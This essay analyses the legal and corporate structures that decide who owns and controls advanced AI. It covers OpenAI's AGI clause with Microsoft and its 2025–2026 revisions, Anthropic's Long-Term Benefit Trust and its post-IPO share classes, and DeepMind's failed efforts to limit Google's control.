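The question of who owns OpenAI's AGI has a different answer depending on whether it means who has title to it, who has a licence to use it, who shares in the profits, or who appoints the people who make decisions about it.

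| Meaning of "own" | Who has it at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Title to the weights, code and research | The for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC |
| A licence to use the system | Microsoft, through 2032; customers, on the terms they are offered |
| A share of the profits | The stockholders, including Microsoft (27% at the restructuring) and the OpenAI Foundation (26%) |
| The power to appoint those who decide | The Foundation, through its Class N shares |

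In June 2015 Altman proposed keeping ownership of the technology and decisions about its use together. The foundation would own the technology, and five people (Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) would decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever that was not obvious. OpenAI later moved nearly all of its intellectual property into the company that the nonprofit controlled. The Foundation can now influence who uses an AGI only through the directors it appoints, its approval rights and its safety committee. It may also use the PBC's models free of charge, as far as it reasonably needs them.

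A licence can give its holder nearly as much as ownership would. After Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020, Altman assured Musk that OpenAI could still release its own work, but he also wrote, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products". A licensee with its own copy can run the model without OpenAI's help. It must stop when the licence ends, but if it continues in secret, OpenAI has to find out and go to court.

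### The clause that excluded AGI

Microsoft's licence originally gave it no commercial rights to an AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had built one. OpenAI insisted on this term, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the limit through later versions of the deal.

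The clause let OpenAI sell its early technology to pay for research without selling the technology its mission was about. Willison quotes a scenario the columnist Matt Levine imagined in 2023, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, its board sends the investors a cheque for their capped returns, and the company goes back to working for humanity. The investors are furious but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to these terms.

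Microsoft would probably have had more recourse than Levine's investors. Courts generally expect parties to use contractual discretion in good faith, so Microsoft could have argued that OpenAI had declared AGI merely to escape the deal. The AGI would also have been running in Microsoft's data centres, since Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The nonprofit's directors had learned in November 2023 how much they depended on Microsoft's computing power.

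The two companies could also have argued for years about whether a system was AGI. Their 2019 contract, which became public at the Musk trial, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The Charter's definition is almost the same but uses the plural "systems". If OpenAI had a dozen specialised models that together did most jobs better than people, but no single model did, they might be AGI under the Charter but not under the contract.

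The phrase "most economically valuable work" is harder to apply. Suppose a model outperforms people at 90% of desk work, measured by wages, and at no physical work. If desk work earns half of all wages, the model covers 45% of paid work and is not AGI. If desk work earns 60%, the same model covers 54% and is AGI. The measure may also shift as AI improves. Once a machine does a task cheaply, people stop paying much for it, so work the machine can't do makes up a larger share of economically valuable work.

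### The profit test

OpenAI and Microsoft later added a profit threshold to the definition. In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under its terms, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. OpenAI's documents for investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to meet both.

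The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have met it with a convincing forecast, even though it did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Microsoft could have answered with its own forecast.

The profit target may also have risen over time. Microsoft's profit caps, as the court in Musk's case listed them, totalled $92 billion. If the target followed the caps, three of the largest cap's 20% yearly increases would have raised Microsoft's part of it to about $136 billion. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned dossier based on court papers, adds that each investment came with a development agreement granting Microsoft exclusive cloud and commercial rights.

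An investor would naturally want this test, but it changed the clause's purpose. Under the Charter's definition, OpenAI would keep a system for its mission once the system could do most people's work. With the profit test added, OpenAI could do so only if the system could also earn enough to pay Microsoft and the other early investors in full. If a system could run a research laboratory without human help but nobody could show how it would earn $100 billion, Microsoft could keep using it.

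According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly concerned that it would declare this prematurely. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI planned to declare AGI based on a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. If those claims are true, the basis for the declaration was weak, because programming is only one occupation.

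OpenAI may also have reserved less than it seemed. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. That appears to include AGI, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2023 assurance to the Senate that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit.

### The October 2025 terms

The companies signed a new agreement as part of the restructuring, and OpenAI (2025) published a summary on 28 October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI gave up the central protection in the 2019 clause by allowing Microsoft to use an AGI.

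Verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's research methods, though that access would have stopped after 2030 in any case.

The companies' definition of research covers the confidential methods for developing models and any models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. So once the panel had verified AGI, Microsoft could have lost access to an AGI that OpenAI kept for its own staff, while retaining access to one that OpenAI sold to customers.

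TechRadar pointed out that the summary does not explain who would sit on the panel, who would choose the members or how they would decide. The panel could reject a declaration of AGI but apparently could not make one. The power to reject was a sensible precaution against OpenAI declaring AGI early to stop paying Microsoft. But if OpenAI made no declaration because it wanted to avoid public alarm or new regulation, the panel would have nothing to verify.

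Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", which appear to limit how much computing power Microsoft could use to train them. OpenAI said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but gave no figures. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies and no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing power.

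### The April 2026 amendment

These terms lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it and Microsoft said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether AGI had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) each published the same list of new terms.

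Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue it earns from OpenAI's models.

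The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is no longer in force. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report, also describes the clause as scrapped and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." OpenAI wanted to go ahead with a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon that Microsoft had considered suing over.

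The Irish Times reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of what it earns from its products. It also reports that OpenAI is winding down transfers of its most advanced research, except what Microsoft needs to sell the products. It says Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but the companies' own wording is "through 2032", which is more reliable.

The main licence and payment terms no longer depend on AGI, but other terms in the unpublished contract may. The April announcement does not mention the compute thresholds. If they are still in force, a declaration of AGI would free Microsoft from a limit on its own models. The safety guardrails for models built after AGI may also remain, in which case somebody would have to decide when they apply. Neither company has said whether the panel still exists.

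Microsoft has meanwhile become less dependent on OpenAI. Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that the company was developing its own frontier models by June.

### If OpenAI declares AGI in 2028

Suppose OpenAI declares in January 2028 that its newest model is AGI and starts selling it. Microsoft may use the model and sell access to it through 2032 because, according to The Decoder, its licence now applies regardless of how far the technology advances. Microsoft keeps everything it earns this way. Amazon and other cloud companies can also offer the AGI if OpenAI agrees, though OpenAI normally has to launch its products on Azure first. Everyone else depends on the prices and conditions these companies set.

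To see who gets paid, suppose that OpenAI takes in $200 billion a year, has costs of $110 billion besides its payments to Microsoft, and pays out all its profit. Suppose also that the stockholders have the same percentages as at the restructuring. The companies have not published the cap on Microsoft's revenue share, so the table shows 2028 twice, once with the cap too far off to limit that year's payment and once with only $10 billion left to pay before the cap is reached.

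| Year | Microsoft's revenue share | Microsoft's dividend | Foundation's dividend | Other stockholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, well below the cap | $40 billion | $13.5 billion | $13 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 2028, $10 billion left under the cap | $10 billion | $21.6 billion | $20.8 billion | $37.6 billion |
| 2031 | $0 | $24.3 billion | $23.4 billion | $42.3 billion |

In the first row, Microsoft receives $53.5 billion, about four times as much as the Foundation, although they own nearly equal stakes. Under the October 2025 terms, the revenue share would have ended once the panel verified AGI. The Foundation would then have received $23.4 billion, leaving aside any payments still owed from earlier years. Without the AGI trigger, the Foundation could be about $10 billion worse off in such a year. But OpenAI also gained the cap and the freedom to sell through Amazon, which may partly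 explain why it has $200 billion of revenue to share.

The declaration would not change the Foundation's powers. Its safety committee could still halt the release, and its board could still replace the PBC's directors. But the Foundation could not cancel Microsoft's licence, and it could set the AGI's price or choose its customers only by appointing directors who would do as it wished.

The committee's power to contain an AGI depends largely on whether Microsoft already has the weights. Until Microsoft has them, the committee can keep the AGI inside OpenAI, although Microsoft might sue if the contract entitles it to the model. Once Microsoft has a copy, the committee can still make the PBC stop selling the AGI, but it has no authority over Microsoft. The PBC would then have to rely on the contract's safety guardrails, if they are still in force, and persuade Microsoft or a court that they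 cover the danger.

OpenAI might prefer to keep the AGI internal and use it for AI research. Microsoft's claim would then be weak if the companies still treat internal models as research. The public would have no access, and perhaps only people inside OpenAI would know how capable the system was.

### Whether a contract can reserve AGI for humanity

OpenAI and Microsoft made billions of dollars depend on the term AGI, though neither chief executive thought much of it. Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Nadella had dismissed the idea of companies declaring that they had reached AGI, as The Decoder noted. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aim to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and they say they will "define what that means" when the time comes. A laboratory can work towards a goal it hasn't yet defined, but a contract that leaves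 its main term open gives a large advantage to the party that later defines it.

A more careful contract could list the particular abilities that would count as AGI and let outsiders test for them. The testers would need access to unreleased models, no financial interest in either company, and the right to find that AGI had arrived even if OpenAI had not declared it. The companies were able to agree on something measurable when they set compute thresholds to limit Microsoft's own models. But computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it.

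Even a perfect definition of AGI would only have excluded Microsoft. OpenAI would have kept the AGI, and whether humanity benefited would have depended on what its board did with it. That was a reasonable plan in 2019, when the nonprofit ran the whole company and every investor had accepted that the mission came first. It would protect the public less today, because the PBC owns the technology and its directors may weigh profit against the mission on everything except safety and security.

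The clause was also easy to remove, since only the two companies had to agree. The Decoder reports that Altman and Nadella negotiated the 2026 changes personally. The California memorandum requires the Foundation's approval for a sale of the PBC's material assets, but does not clearly require it for a change to a licence, and gives Bonta no express right to advance notice of such a change. The clause did give OpenAI bargaining power, because Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights partly to be free of it. OpenAI used that power to gain access to other cloud companies' customers, and the public received nothing it could enforce.

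The reservation would have been harder to bargain away if the charity itself had kept title to any AGI, or a veto over licensing one. To give up either right, the Foundation's directors would have had to dispose of charitable property and justify the price to two attorneys general. That difficulty would also have made the arrangement less attractive to investors. Microsoft was willing to give up exclusivity to remove a much weaker restriction, so a charity that insisted on a stronger one would probably have raised less money.

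## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that all seven of Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI, and that one of them, Dario Amodei, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter. They started Anthropic in 2021 without putting a charity in charge of it or reserving AGI for anyone. Anthropic owns its models outright. Unusually, a trust elects most of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

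### How the trust got its seats

The founders first incorporated Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). Its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to developing advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to copies that an outsider obtained from the state (Willison, 2026). Later versions changed this to "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The newer wording gives a board a slightly better reason to reject a benefit that looks risky in the long term, but both versions only require directors to balance the purpose against profit.

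Anthropic explained in 2023 why it wanted more than public benefit corporation (PBC) status. A PBC's directors still answer only to its stockholders. Customers can at least bargain with the company over price and terms, but its AI could also harm people who never bought anything from it and have no such influence. The founders therefore wanted people who would not profit from a risky decision to control some of the board seats.

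Anthropic's lawyers set up a purpose trust under Delaware law with the same purpose as the company, and Anthropic created a class of shares for it, Class T. The trust was to elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, giving it a majority within four years. Investors in the same funding round got the right to elect one director. Anthropic phased the trust in because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in the design.

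By September 2026 the trust filled four of the board's seven seats, according to loops's reading of that month's certificate in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and, loops infers, Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Common stockholders had elected Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

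The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees had still not filled it in early October. If the six remaining directors split three against three, the certificate let the chief executive break the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, then, the trust could not count on a majority of the board's votes, even though it was entitled to fill four of the seven seats.

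### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Matheny and Christiano left the trust within about a year.

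The trustees now elect their own successors. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, write that the trustees must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive but don't need their consent. Each trustee serves for one year at a time. The designers wanted the trustees to review one another often, but short terms also make it easy to drop a colleague who causes trouble for the company.

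Shah still chairs the trust. Newer trustees include former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The appointments support him, since the trust has lost Christiano and gained an economist and an astrophysicist. In the trust's defence, its main job is to pick directors, which takes judgement about people more than knowledge of machine learning. Narasimhan, for one, comes from an industry that has to test its products for years before it may sell them. But if a director reports that a model is safe enough, the trustees need somebody who can tell whether that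 is true.

### What the trust can and cannot do

The trust elects and removes its own directors on Anthropic's board. It has no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally and no claim on profits. It can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, although the directors it elects can vote to do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. Under the powers Anthropic has described, it can do that only through its directors.

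Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes certain steps. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Anthropic might therefore have to warn the trustees before granting a licence like Microsoft's, under which OpenAI hands over a copy of its models, if the model were powerful enough. Neither example covers an ordinary product release. The trustees can ask for any information or resources they reasonably need, but Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

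The directors the trust elects have the same balancing duty as the rest of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing. A director who simply followed the trustees' instructions would neglect that duty. OpenAI's directors, by comparison, may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. If Hastings and his colleagues voted to release a risky model because Anthropic needed the revenue, and did so carefully and without a personal stake, a court would probably let the decision stand.

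The trustees' influence depends on choosing cautious directors in the first place. If they learned that the board would release a dangerous model within days, they would have to remove directors, find replacements and hope that the new board reversed the decision in time. Anthropic wants the trustees to make sure that its leaders have reason to test models for catastrophic risks, or to protect the models from foreign spies, even if a rival gets to market first. It does not expect them to intervene in everyday business.

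### The stockholder override

A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, which is the most common objection to the arrangement. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that argues Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but raises the same objection, that a supermajority of investors can end the trust.

Anthropic announced this override in 2023 but did not say what share of the votes it required. At 75%, a few large investors and the founders might together have been able to end the trust, while at 95%, anyone with a little over 5% of the votes could have protected it. Anthropic said only that the required majority would rise as the trust gained seats, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

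The company defends an override by arguing that the trust is an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right the first time. That is a fair point, because the trustees choose their own successors and no outside electorate can remove them. If they began electing incompetent directors, a court could step in only if they had broken the terms of the trust, and bad judgement alone might not be enough.

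Anthropic gave the power to correct the trustees to its stockholders, who profit from the decisions the trustees are supposed to question. It could have also required approval from a judge or an independent person. Stockholders could still have fixed a bad design, but it would have been harder for them to remove an inconvenient trustee.

The certificate of incorporation looks more protective than critics suggest. In the September 2026 version, loops found nothing that lets other stockholders overrule the trust. One provision lets Class T shares turn into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several other classes. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment to the certificate that would damage its special rights.

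This protection depends on the trust agreement. If stockholders can rewrite that agreement, they can replace the trustees with people who will consent to the conversion. In early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed was public. The voting agreement could restrict whom the trust may elect. loops urged Anthropic to publish both and thought the listing might lead to their disclosure.

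These two contracts contain no customer's secrets and no research that a rival could use, so the legitimate reason for keeping some company contracts private hardly applies to them. Anthropic has presented the trust to the public as a safeguard, and people can't judge it without knowing who can disable it.

### What changed with the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The trust kept its four seats after the listing, but the founders received a new class of shares, which changed who can overrule the trust.

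| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| A | The public and most other stockholders | The remaining 49.9% |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
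| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |

At Anthropic, only Class A and Class N shares give their holders a share of the company's value. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but their Class N shares carry no general vote. Class N shares normally become Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires them. OpenAI's Class N shares are different and let the OpenAI Foundation choose directors.

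The founders wanted extra votes because they own so little of the company. Amodei has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each founder has one vote within the founders' company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so if they decide by simple majority, four people control 50.1% of the general vote. The founders still have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express lists holdings that total about 1.7 billion shares, including options, which were worth about $141 billion at the offer price of $83.

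On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This largely addresses the fear that Amazon and Google would end it, because outside investors can't win any vote that counts the founders' 50.1% unless some founders join them. But the founders run the company that the trust is supposed to check. If Amodei and his co-founders wanted to release a model that the trust's directors considered too dangerous, and the directors blocked its release, the founders and their employees would be the people best placed to overrule the trust.

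The employees are a partial safeguard. Their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, so those with the most votes are giving away much of their gains. They still have an interest in a high share price, which would mean more money for the causes they support. In 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated its board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could do the same, but they also have a formal vote, which at least lets them object to the trust's decision without wrecking the company.

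UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other stockholders and will not lose voting power if the company issues more shares.

The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuses it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. This is an odd effect for a body meant to keep the board independent of management. But the trust still chooses its four directors, and two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October.

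The founders' control can end. If fewer than three of the seven remain at Anthropic for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile investor could not replace them all at once, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company. By his account, Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world well before then.

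Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, The Standard reports. They would therefore still have to balance the mission against profit, but no one responsible for protecting the mission would choose them.

### If the trust's directors halt a release

Suppose the trust has filled all four of its board seats, and those four directors vote to halt a new model because they think it is unsafe. The other three directors vote to release it, and several large investors also want it released.

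Opponents of the four directors' decision could first ask the trustees to replace those directors, which could happen within days if the trustees are willing. Replacing the other three directors would achieve nothing, because they already agree with the opponents. Since the listing, an investor with $2 million of shares can also sue over the balance between profit and the mission. The four directors would probably win such a suit, because their decision was informed and disinterested.

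The investors' remaining option is to overrule the trust. They can't do this by amending the certificate without the board's support, because Delaware law requires the board to propose the amendment, and the trust's directors are a majority of the board. They would have to use whatever route the founders and employees have. If that takes a stockholders' meeting, Delaware requires at least ten days' notice, and a listed company usually needs several more weeks to prepare the papers. The times below are estimates on that basis, and the table assumes that the trustees and the founders each decide by simple majority.

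| What the investors try | Whose agreement they need | Time | Effect on the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the trust to replace its directors | Three of the five trustees | Days | Could end it |
| Replacing the other three directors | Four of the seven founders | One to three months | None |
| Suing the four directors | Nobody's | Months or years | Probably none |
| Overruling the trust | The founders and enough employees | One to three months, or less if they can consent in writing | Could end it |

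If the founders support the halt, the investors can do little except sell their shares. If the founders oppose it, the trust's directors can hold the model back for perhaps a few months. Even that delay would be useful, because regulators would have time to examine the model and the founders would have to overrule their own safeguard in public.

The trust's four directors now also have enough votes to dismiss Amodei, if all four agree. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. At that time the trust elected only a minority of the board. If the directors dismissed Amodei now and the staff refused to accept it, they would face the same problem as OpenAI's directors.

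Anthropic's financial commitments would add to the pressure. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. It has to pay $69.8 billion of this within twelve months. It must also pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion over several years for cloud services, whether or not it uses them, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Google's and Amazon's shares may have no general vote, but the two companies are also creditors that Anthropic can't easily ignore.

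The company can afford to wait for a while, however. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company expected another $79.4 billion or so from the listing. Together, these sums are about three times what falls due on those commitments within a year, before other costs. A board that delayed one model by six months would disappoint investors but probably not ruin the company.

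On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The prospectus is more guarded, and thezvi reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to build better AI. The two are consistent if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would finish its own safety checks. An investor who thought he had promised more could try to sue under securities law, but nobody could use his promise to make the trust act.

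### If the trustees do nothing

Trustees can also fail by being passive. They might re-elect directors who approve one dangerous release after another, or leave a seat empty for years. Under the trust agreement, the company can sue them, and so can stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but the public cannot. General trust law usually lets a trustee sue the other trustees over a breach, but the agreement may limit that.

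None of these plaintiffs is likely to complain that the trustees are too lax. The company would need its board's approval to sue, and the trustees elect most of the board. Long-standing stockholders are more likely to object to trustees who cost them money. The waiting period stops a hedge fund from buying shares one week and suing the next. It also favours the founders, who have owned their shares since the beginning and are among the few sure to meet it.

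Even a willing plaintiff would have to show that the trustees had breached their duty, which is to use their powers to see that Anthropic responsibly balances profit, the interests of the people it affects and its mission. The trustees could easily defend five months without a fourth director as a careful search, but two years would be harder to defend. A judge could order them to fill the seat, or replace them if they refused, but would be reluctant to tell them whom to elect. Trustees accused of keeping a reckless director could reply that profit is part of the balance they have to protect.

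If the trust had been charitable, an attorney general could have sued to enforce it. But a trust that must also look after the interests of Anthropic's stockholders would have had trouble qualifying as charitable. For it to qualify, the founders would have had to give the trustees a narrower purpose that included humanity's benefit but not investors' returns.

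## DeepMind and xAI: commitments refused or withdrawn

The OpenAI Foundation answers to an attorney general, and Anthropic's trust can elect most of the company's directors even if its managers object. Nobody has a comparable right at Google DeepMind or at Musk's xAI. DeepMind's founders tried for years to keep AGI out of Google's sole control. Musk founded xAI with a public purpose, but the company dropped it about a year later.

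### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in January 2014 for about $600 million. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reports that the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board, so that Google could not take the technology unilaterally. His account of the contract rests on one anonymous source. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about the agreement.

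If the source is right, this was a more ambitious promise than the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because it was supposed to keep AGI from the company's owner rather than from an investor. But suppose DeepMind had built an AGI and the Ethics Board had refused to let Google use it for its search engine. To enforce the agreement, DeepMind would have had to sue Google. DeepMind's directors would have decided whether to sue, and Google could have replaced them with people willing to cancel the agreement. The founders could have sued only if the contract gave them rights of their own, and Hodson mentions only the two companies as parties.

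Hassabis also had some practical power. Many of DeepMind's researchers were more loyal to him than to Google, and Google would rather have kept them at a semi-independent DeepMind than lost them to Facebook. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much such loyalty can achieve. But it protects whatever the popular leader wants, and it is a weaker safeguard if he changes his mind or resigns.

DeepMind's health division shows how easily a parent company can remove an outside reviewer. In 2016 Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology to oversee the division's work with hospital patients' data. Google created its own health business in November 2018 and soon took over DeepMind's main health product, and the panel was disbanded as a result.

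### The attempt to leave Google

Hassabis and Suleyman also tried to take DeepMind out of Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) cites Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, who writes that lawyers and bankers worked on this for three years. Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, pledged $1 billion towards it.

DeepMind's founders proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Their reason, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the website techyes, was that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

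British nonprofits are often companies limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can buy it or use a block of shareholder votes to replace its board. Its members promise a small sum towards its debts if it fails, and they usually take no profit. If DeepMind had adopted this form with a public purpose in its constitution, its directors would have owed their loyalty to that purpose. Google could have stayed on as a funder or customer, with whatever rights it negotiated. DeepMind would probably also have had to become a charity for a public official to supervise it, and the published accounts do not say that the founders wanted this.

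Money was a serious obstacle to DeepMind's independence. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and billed other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, £54 million. At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted less than three years. An independent DeepMind would therefore have needed either Google's continued support or another very rich backer, who might have wanted control in return.

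Late in April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. The Journal made the news public on 21 May, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. DeepMind told the press that it had explored different structures within Alphabet, and that it still had operational autonomy and its parent's full support.

Google had an understandable reason to refuse. It had bought DeepMind and covered years of its losses, and the founders were asking it to give up control just as the research was becoming valuable. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors would have had to explain to stockholders what the company was getting in return, and a promise that AGI would be under better control might not have been enough.

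### Why a subsidiary cannot bind its owner

DeepMind could not have solved the problem by writing a mission into its own constitution. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, an entry in the British company register, shows that a holding company has at least 75% of DeepMind's votes and can appoint or remove its directors. Alphabet owns that holding company. Under English law, 75% of the votes is also enough to rewrite a company's constitution, known as its articles. A company can entrench an article so that changing it takes more than 75%, but the members can still change it if they all agree, and a sole member can do so alone. Google could therefore have approved an article dedicating AGI to humanity and later deleted it.

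DeepMind's directors have the ordinary duty of British directors. DeepMind's statement for 2024, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, says that they acted in good faith to promote the company's "long-term success". Under section 172, success means benefit to the company's members as a whole, although directors must also consider employees, customers, the community and the environment. The section allows a company to adopt a different purpose, but here too the choice belongs to the owner.

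To restrain Google, someone outside its corporate group would have needed a right that Google could not revoke on its own. An independent foundation might have held a special share with a veto over AGI, or a contract it could enforce in its own name. Google would have had to agree to either arrangement. The founders were in the best position to insist on one in 2013, because they could still refuse to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash then, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. After the sale, the founders needed Google's permission.

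### How Google reviews its AGI work

Singh reports that when the talks ended, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was responsible for reviewing DeepMind's work. In April 2025, Google DeepMind described newer bodies in a post called *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. An AGI Safety Council led by Legg studies the risks and recommends precautions. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, also run by DeepMind executives, which checks projects against Google's AI Principles.

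Google appoints the members of these councils, can dissolve them, and writes the principles they apply. In February 2025, it removed a pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and no outside body had to approve the change. The councils may still do careful work, and Legg has been thinking about the dangers of AGI for longer than almost anyone in the industry.

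Google now also manages DeepMind more directly. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the unit day to day as a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis can still advise on AGI strategy, but if he and Pichai disagree about releasing a model, the person in charge of the model works for Pichai.

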